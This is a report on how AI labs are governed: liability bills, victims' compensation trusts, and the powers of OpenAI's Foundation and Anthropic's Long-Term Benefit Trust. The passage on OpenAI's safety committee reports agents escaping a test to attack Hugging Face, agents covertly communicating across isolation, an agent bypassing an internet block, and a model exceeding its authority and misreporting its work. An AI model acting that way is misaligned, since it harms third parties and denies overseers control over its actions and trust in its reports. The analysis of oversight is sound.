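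More proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Criminal liability matters here because, as Shavell noted, the threat of prison can deter people who have no more money to lose. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act addresses involuntary creditors most directly, because it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

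*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the opposite approach. Developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies, and those that met a higher standard of care would be protected from injury lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This has some appeal for disasters that no company could pay for, because participating developers would have to take precautions in advance. But the hospital would then have to claim its repair bill from the hackers, who are probably abroad and won't pay voluntarily. A compensation fund would make the exchange fairer.

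### When victims became shareholders

People injured by a company have ended up owning a large part of it several times, mostly through trusts set up in asbestos bankruptcies. Johns-Manville, once America's largest asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits it expected. Its reorganisation created a trust for people with asbestos diseases. The trust received cash, insurance money, bonds, half of the common stock with rights to as much as 80%, and a claim on up to a fifth of the company's profits.

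The trust at first paid claims in full, but it ran short of money within two years because far more people applied than predicted. A judge halted payments in 1990. When they resumed, the trust paid ten cents on the dollar, which it cut to five in 2001. That year Berkshire Hathaway bought the company for about $1.9 billion, and the trust received roughly three quarters of the price.

The trust owned most of the shares, which did give it influence, and the trustees used that influence to seek cash. In 1996 the company sold its packaging business and paid shareholders a large special dividend. The trustees had little choice, since their duty was to pay sick people and the company had already left the asbestos business.

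PG&E, a California utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after its equipment had started several deadly wildfires. It settled with the victims for a nominal $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in shares. The Fire Victim Trust received about 22% of the company, making it the largest shareholder. Insurers that had already paid out on burned houses settled for $11 billion, all in cash.

The victims' shares were worth about $4.3 billion when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, instead of the planned $6.75 billion. The trust waited for the price to recover and sold its last shares at the end of 2023. It has paid roughly 70% of the value of approved claims. While the trust held shares, people who had lost their homes to PG&E's fires depended on the company's share price, which another fire could lower, and had reason to want higher electricity prices.

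Owning shares in PG&E gave the trust little visible influence on safety. California's regulator applied the pressure, by attaching conditions to the reorganisation that could eventually lead to PG&E losing its licence. Both trusts held shares to turn them into money. Victims who owned part of an AI lab would be in the same position, and might need the lab to release its next model quickly so that they could be paid.

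### What the public can borrow from creditors

If votes and shares are wrong for people at risk, some of a creditor's other protections are more promising. British directors must give creditors' interests more weight as insolvency approaches. A similar rule could make a lab's directors give public safety more weight as tests show a model becoming more dangerous. The rule would have to depend on the danger rather than the company's finances, because a lab with $100 billion in the bank can still release a dangerous model. A law could refer to the levels of dangerous capability that labs already define in their safety frameworks, but it couldn't leave the definitions entirely to the labs.

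Limits on payments to shareholders would help less. Lenders restrict dividends to keep money in the company, but young labs spend their money on computing power. Requiring labs to carry more insurance as their models become more capable would do more to keep money available for victims.

Creditors' information rights are a good model for protecting people whom AI might harm. A bank asks to see a borrower's accounts before any default, and an insurer or a public representative could similarly receive a lab's safety test results. This would cost little and would work even when nobody knows who the victims will be.

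Courts have also appointed representatives for people who can't yet know that they need one. In the Manville case the court appointed a lawyer to act for people who had breathed asbestos but had not fallen ill, and Congress later required such a representative in asbestos reorganisations that bar future claims. A permanent representative for people whom AI might injure would need the right to sue before the harm occurs, including to ask a court to delay a release, because damages are useless after a catastrophe. That right should probably begin with whether the lab ran the tests it promised and showed the results to its board, since judges could decide that but are badly placed to decide within a week whether a model is safe.

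## Can a charitable foundation represent humanity's interest at OpenAI?

A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been a permanent representative for outsiders at OpenAI since before the company had investors. It chooses the company's directors and must use that power to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation is an oversight body, meaning a foundation or trust with power over a company's board and a duty to serve a stated purpose. Its legal powers are strong, but its directors may be too close to the company, and may know too little about what happens inside it, to use those powers well.

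### A company controlled by a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment returned $5 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion.

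The nonprofit's board also ran the company. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit had no members, so its directors chose their own successors and nobody could vote them out.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

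Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board. On Sunday, talks on his return failed and the board named an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Hours later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.

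The directors still had all the legal powers they had on Friday. But if they had held out, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on. The same work would then have continued at a company with no special duty to humanity. In the end the directors weren't willing to let OpenAI collapse, although, according to the employees' letter, they had told executives that doing so could be consistent with its mission.

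Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. In return, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the board and Altman had lost trust in each other, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. This contradicted what many people had assumed, that a cautious board had tried to stop a reckless chief executive. The lawyers thought the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. He then rejoined the board.

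That finding deserves some weight because the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. But the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published the full report.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by pointing to the review. If Toner is right, the board's loss of trust in Altman was also a safety concern, because part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive and can't oversee safety if they don't believe him.

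On either account, the board had lawful grounds to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The fault may lie with these directors rather than with the governance structure. A board that had warned Microsoft, explained itself to the staff and lined up a respected successor might have succeeded, but it would still have needed the consent of people who had no formal say in the decision.

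### What the Foundation gave up and kept in 2025

OpenAI next planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It changed course after objections from the attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where it operates, who are legally responsible for overseeing charities. Under the revised plan, completed in October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the renamed nonprofit stayed in charge.

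The investors' caps disappeared and the Foundation received ordinary equity instead, about 26% of the company. To see what that exchange meant, suppose that investors and employees could have collected at most $300 billion between them under the caps. (This figure is invented, because OpenAI never published the total.)

| Value of the company ($ billion) | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% of the equity |
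|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 9,700 | 2,600 |

The Foundation is better off than under the profit caps if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. It also has rights to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and the rights at $26.8 billion. The Foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calculates that a funding round in March 2026 could have diluted it to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

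The Foundation's control comes from a special share class, Class N, rather than from that percentage. The rights of these shares appear in the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. While the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most new kinds of stock with the right to vote for directors.

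The Foundation's control has two weaknesses. The memorandum calls the power to appoint directors "sole" but not the power to remove them, so other shareholders may have some say in removals. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a cut in its own rights, but the memorandum does not give the state a veto.

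### A rule that money doesn't count

The most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The public benefit form alone would still require them to weigh profit. In the earlier example of a model that could help criminals break into hospitals, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $350 million that shareholders stood to lose by waiting.

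But a director can still use the mission to argue for making money. They could say that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival gets ahead. Both claims might be true, and an outsider can't tell whether the director believes them or just wants the revenue. OpenAI does consider its rivals when it makes safety decisions. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which the company complained that it often has to make these decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

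The rule also depends on what counts as a safety matter. Releasing a dangerous model plainly counts, but setting a tight deadline for a test, or assigning three engineers to monitor it when six would be better, could be treated as ordinary management. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published its definition.

### The same people on both boards

The rule would be easier to trust if the Foundation's directors were independent of the company's. Until September 2026, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would serve only the charity. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking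 CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

Paul Christiano filled the second place on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. He later founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI aligned with human interests. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

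In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Appointing someone with these views does not seem complacent, but *OpenAI Report Card* says it looks like public relations after a summer of bad news.

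Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation had to decide whether to remove that board, those nine would be voting on their own removal, and the other two directors, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of them to form a majority. The memorandum requires annual training for the nine on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps deliver it.

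Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors who served before Christiano. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a business that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Vélez's and Vince's banks are OpenAI customers. Altman has large investments in companies that deal with OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone has acted improperly, and people who understand the industry tend to have interests in it. But the 2019 rules, which restricted directors' stakes in OpenAI itself, would not have covered most of these ties.

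The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's value. If delaying a model reduced that value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper. That is more than the roughly $1 billion it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year, and far more than the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Even a director who cares only about using the Foundation's money to cure diseases would have a reason to want the share price to rise.

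### What the safety committee has done

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra precautions and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee the right to approve safety-related actions. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and sees the same information as its directors.

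The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the arrangement works, but the committee did not have to overcome determined opposition from management, and the reasons for the delays and their length are not public.

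The harder test came that summer. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieces together the warnings that came first:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents that should have been isolated from one another sharing an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required.
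- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

None of these was a decision to release a model, so the committee's clearest power did not apply. Its approval right might have let it stop the test, but only if someone had told it about the warnings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. The company has said the committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the attack.

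Little is public about the committee's role in OpenAI's later safety decisions. In August the company paused some of the training and testing of Astra, a model with potentially critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September, after an agent bypassed a block on internet access during training, the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Neither report mentions the committee.

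The committee may have insisted on all of these decisions, approved them or merely heard about them. If managers act first because they know the committee would otherwise step in, it is doing its job without leaving any trace. But a company with no foundation above it could also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The shelved release is therefore weak evidence for or against the committee's influence.

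In September, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain published a review of OpenAI's compliance with each term of the 2025 agreements. It rated the company compliant on the Foundation's formal powers and "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only rule, the directors' independence and the Foundation's resources. The complaint about resources is the most telling, because the committee consists of part-time directors and the reviewers found no public sign that it had any staff of its own. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

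The reviewers had to rely on public information, so "potentially noncompliant" often means that OpenAI hasn't shown otherwise. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered them point by point. It could settle several of their questions by publishing the committee's contract and saying what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack.

Outside inspectors might help with the shortage of staff. In November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began independent assessments of the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would strengthen the committee most if they reported to it directly, so that bad news didn't have to go through management first.

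### Who can go to court for humanity?

Humanity is the Foundation's beneficiary but can't sue it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) acknowledges that under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. His office also gets regular meetings with both organisations and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes.

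Other people have no such rights under the memorandum. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over its own losses, but not because OpenAI's directors considered profit when they should have considered the mission. The Foundation owns enough shares to bring a derivative suit against those directors, but the nine people who sit on both boards would be authorising a case against themselves.

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued to enforce its original mission, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed that mission by becoming a for-profit business. The case went to trial, and he lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). Musk also owned a rival lab, which made him an awkward representative of the public's interest. But his lawsuit made OpenAI's directors testify under oath, and much of what outsiders know about the safety committee comes from that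 testimony.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

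The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which the state could also use against a lab with no foundation. The fines would be small if the court counted each incident once, since 80 violations at $2,500 each, for each of two defendants, come to $400,000. But a court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would matter more than the fines, and might do more for outsiders than the Foundation has done so far.

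Attorneys general have other loyalties too. Californians elected Attorney General Bonta, and his memorandum with OpenAI contains several clauses about jobs, tax revenue and keeping the headquarters in the state. His *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among his achievements. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it in OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. To his credit, Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a future attorney general might not.

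Local interests can prevail over those of a charity's beneficiaries, as they did at the chocolate maker Hershey. A charitable trust that funds a school for poor children controls the company, and in 2002 it decided to sell. Pennsylvania's attorney general was supposed to represent the children, but he was also running for governor, and the townspeople of Hershey could vote in that election. He went to court to stop the sale because it might hurt the town, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that abandoning the sale cost the trust about $850 million.

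### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for its planned 2027 listing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The Class N shares should let the Foundation keep choosing the directors however many ordinary shares the company sells, unless the Foundation agrees to change the terms of the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this, and that the safety committee's contract will remain in force.

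A stock market listing would probably make both OpenAI and the Foundation more sensitive to the share price, since any delay to a model could cause an immediate fall. But the prospectus would also have to describe the Foundation's powers to investors, who would want to know exactly when a committee could stop the company from selling its main product. The public might finally learn these details from the prospectus.

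### How foundations run companies elsewhere

Charitable foundations control several of Denmark's biggest companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the company's shares but 77% of the votes, so its position is broadly like the OpenAI Foundation's.

Companies controlled by foundations have mostly done well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared Danish companies under foundation control with others. The foundations kept their companies longer and replaced managers less often, and their companies borrowed less and were more likely to survive. Some of this may be because founders are more likely to give a foundation a strong business than a failing one. The study also measured patience, which is only part of what OpenAI's mission requires. Patient owners can still pursue profit, but OpenAI's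 Foundation may have to stop its company from making money.

A foundation can replace a company's board and make the change last. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other independent directors said they would leave after the foundation demanded more sweeping changes to the board than they wanted. The foundation's chairman took over as the company's chairman, and there was no staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Novo Nordisk would have kept its patents and factories even if staff had left, and the foundation was trying to improve the company's commercial performance, which broadly matched what other investors wanted. OpenAI's board had neither advantage.

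Henry Hansmann, who had defended shareholder control, and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that Danish companies owned by foundations performed better when there was more distance between the foundation and the business, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. They measured financial performance, so the result doesn't prove that distance would make a lab safer. Their explanation is that directors who don't manage the company can judge its results more objectively because they aren't defending their own decisions, and this should also apply to a lab.

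By that standard the OpenAI Foundation is badly designed. More separation from the company could leave directors poorly informed, which was Toner's complaint about the outside directors in 2023. A more independent board would therefore need its own staff and its own access to test results. The memorandum requires at least two directors who serve only the charity. If the Foundation raised that number to six out of eleven, those directors would be a majority and could overrule the company without reversing their own decisions.

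## Can an independent trust represent the public's interest at Anthropic?

Anthropic's overseers are further removed from the company than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are from OpenAI. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help it keep to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors but are not directors themselves, and they are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. But they control less of the board than the Foundation does at OpenAI.

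### A trust without beneficiaries

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue the trustees if they misuse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it serves an aim rather than particular people. It holds a single Anthropic Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. The trustees vote it as a unit, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

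Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, its founding documents have to give someone else the right to do so. Anthropic's trust gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. So if the trustees neglect humanity's interests, those who can take them to court are mostly the people they are supposed to restrain.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the final prospectus lists five trustee positions, one of them vacant at the time. Under its rules, trustees serve one-year terms, can be reappointed any number of times, and must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone.

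Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three other members: Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original five members. thezvi thinks the current members look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That assessment seems fair, though a trust that mainly picks directors may need good judges of people more than it needs engineers.

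The trust's power was meant to grow in stages. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, with the exact timing depending partly on how much money it raised. The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. It gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, well ahead of the deadline.

Kreps resigned in May 2026. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. During those months the trust had three directors on a board of six, and the charter gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties. The trust therefore had no working majority while Anthropic was drawing up the share structure for its stock market listing.

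### The vote that could overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it wanted the failsafe because the trust was an experiment. If the trust worked badly, the company would otherwise be stuck with trustees whom nobody could vote out. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because there would be less need to experiment and more at stake.

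Anthropic didn't say how large the supermajorities were. Critics objected that without those numbers nobody could tell whether the trust had any real power. If a few big investors could trigger the failsafe, they argued, the trust would have authority only as long as those investors allowed it.

In 2024, AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published the relevant part of the charter. It contained two routes:

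- The first needed three groups to agree: the founders, at least half of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock.
- The second needed at least 85% of all the votes that stockholders could generally cast, leaving out the trust's own.

Suppose the founders held 20% of the votes at the time. The other stockholders would have held 80%, which was too little to use the second route without the founders, and the first route explicitly required the founders' support. Overruling the trust would therefore have required some of the founders and a great many investors to act together.

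These thresholds may not have been the failsafe, though. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interpreted the charter as keeping the Class T stock in existence until the trust decided to convert it, and called that reading "crazy" because it left stockholders with no override. loops reached much the same conclusion about the September 2026 charter, which required both a supermajority and the trust's consent for a conversion. Both suspected that the real override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October.

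Anthropic had a reasonable case for some kind of failsafe. Trustees who pick their own successors can become lazy, eccentric or wrong, and a mistake about a powerful technology might be hard to reverse. But stockholders are an odd choice to control it, because they are the most likely to want the trust gone when it is working as intended. A court or a public official could have controlled it instead. The case for keeping the thresholds secret was much weaker, since secrecy prevented outsiders from judging how much protection the trust gave them.

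### Who elects whom since the listing

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The company expects to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private one held alongside it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its structure "novel", which is hard to dispute. It has five share classes, of which the four in the table matter most here. (The fifth, Class E, gives employees a vote on a few special matters.)

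| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Share of the general vote | Directors it elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | None | None | Three of the seven alone, and a fourth with a board committee's consent |
| F | A company formed by seven founders, with one share | None | 50.1% | The other three, because it has a majority of the votes for them |
| A | The public, and the founders and others who own ordinary shares | Ordinary | 49.9% | None that the founders oppose |
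| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None | None |

The 50.1% stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can outvote every public shareholder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If two founders left, three would be enough.

This separates votes from money more completely than anything at Meta or Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has to keep a large block of Meta's shares to keep his votes, whereas the Anthropic founders' voting rights don't depend on their economic stake, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains. That is a serious defect according to the residual-claimant argument.

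In practice, the founders own shares. Their holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, so each founder had roughly $20 billion at stake at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would still leave each of them with about $4 billion and the same interest in the share price as any other rich shareholder.

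One argument for giving the seven founders control anyway is that they have run Anthropic together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, a record that investors lack. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, where one man holds power. Seven people can restrain one another if they don't all think alike, but these seven have worked together for years, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings.

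Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before counting the extra shares that the underwriters could buy, but neither can vote on general matters because they hold Class N shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in the private sale. Most of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. If Class N shares carried these votes, suppliers and competitors would have a large say in a lab that depends on them. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction binds the partner without lowering the price a later owner would pay.

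Suppliers without votes still have influence over Anthropic, because their contracts give them rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### The seventh seat

Some news reports say the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. HeadTopics instead reports that the trust elects three, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent before the trust can appoint or remove that seventh director.

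Zinner's reading of the final prospectus largely reconciles the two versions. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats requires additional approval, so "four of seven" is a misleading description of the trust's power.

Suppose the board is deciding whether to delay a profitable model. The three directors elected by the founders want to release it and the trust's three want to wait, so the seventh decides. He is in quite a good position for an independent director, because neither side can punish him on its own. The trust needs the committee's consent to replace him, and the founders can't replace him because only the trust can elect his successor.

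The arrangement works less well when the seat is empty. Each side can then block the other's candidate, and the board has three directors from each. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive would have broken the tie. If Anthropic has kept that rule, a delay favors the founders over the trust. A deadline for filling the seat, with an outsider choosing the director if the two sides missed it, would remove that advantage.

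Anthropic's nominating committee, which limits the trust's majority on the board, doesn't have to be independent. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from that requirement as a "controlled company" because one holder, the trust, elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The requirement for the committee's consent may be recent. In early October, loops listed four trust seats without mentioning this requirement. If so, the trust gave up part of its control over the board just as Anthropic was about to gain public shareholders.

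### What the trust can do

The trust's main power is to remove three of Anthropic's directors at any time and replace them with people who share its concerns. It can't manage the company or give those directors orders, and they owe the same duties to Anthropic and its shareholders as any other director. No known rule at Anthropic requires them to ignore profit in safety decisions, whereas OpenAI's directors must.

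The trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that its authority works only through the choice of directors. With all seven directors voting, dismissing a chief executive takes four votes, so the three directors chosen by the trust would need the support of the seventh director or one of the directors elected by the founders.

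Anthropic's own description of the trust does not say it can stop company decisions, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can. The Class T share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The September charter did require advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trust time to talk to its directors or replace them. That might be enough to prevent a sale that takes months, but not a release that managers decide on in a week.

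A board committee may be more useful here. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills. They can ask managers questions that a trustee outside the company would not know to ask. It is not publicly known whether they can also halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

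Going to court would be harder for the trust than for a moderately rich investor. Now that Anthropic is listed, an investor with $2 million of its stock, or about 24,100 Class A shares at the offer price, can sue to enforce the company's duty to balance profit and public benefit. The trust has one share, which earns nothing and can't be sold, so it probably can't bring such a suit. It could perhaps bring an ordinary derivative suit, but replacing directors would be quicker.

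The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from them. This is more than Delaware law requires. A critical commentary could embarrass the company in front of customers and staff. Their commentary would be a stronger check if they could publish it whenever they chose, not only in a company report.

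### Who can overrule it now?

Early critics worried that large investors would overrule the trust. Since the listing, insiders are the greater concern, because on thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and those votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, so they probably favour staff who joined early and care about the mission.

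This makes the trust safer from Amazon and Google than it seemed in 2023. It also means the founders no longer need outside investors' help to overrule it. Employees are the remaining obstacle and might well resist, but most work for managers the founders appointed, and many own shares that a cautious trust could make less valuable.

OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation and less likely to make the company collapse. But trustees who know they would lose the vote may never begin a dispute, and outsiders would then see no sign that anything had gone wrong.

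#### When the founders leave

The trust will probably gain power as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share disappears and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. Class A shareholders alone will then decide who fills the three general seats. At that point, thezvi expects the trust to run the company.

According to KSL, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, so that only about a third of the seats come up for election at a time. This slows hostile takeovers, but it could also slow the trust in replacing directors. Delaware's default rule for boards of this kind is that stockholders can remove a director early only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless Anthropic's charter lets the trust remove its directors freely, the trust might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had merely stopped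 caring about safety.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but the provisions leave directors wide discretion, and only shareholders could sue over them.

So at present the trust is better understood as a successor to the founders' control than as a check on it. Class N and Class F already keep investors and suppliers from running Anthropic. The trust can prevail against the founders only if the seventh director sides with it and enough employees don't vote to overrule it. This may serve the public well if the founders are as careful as they say. But the real test of the trust will come only after they have gone, and by then the most important decisions about the technology may already have been made.

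### Would OpenAI's Foundation do better?

The two overseers have nearly opposite strengths.

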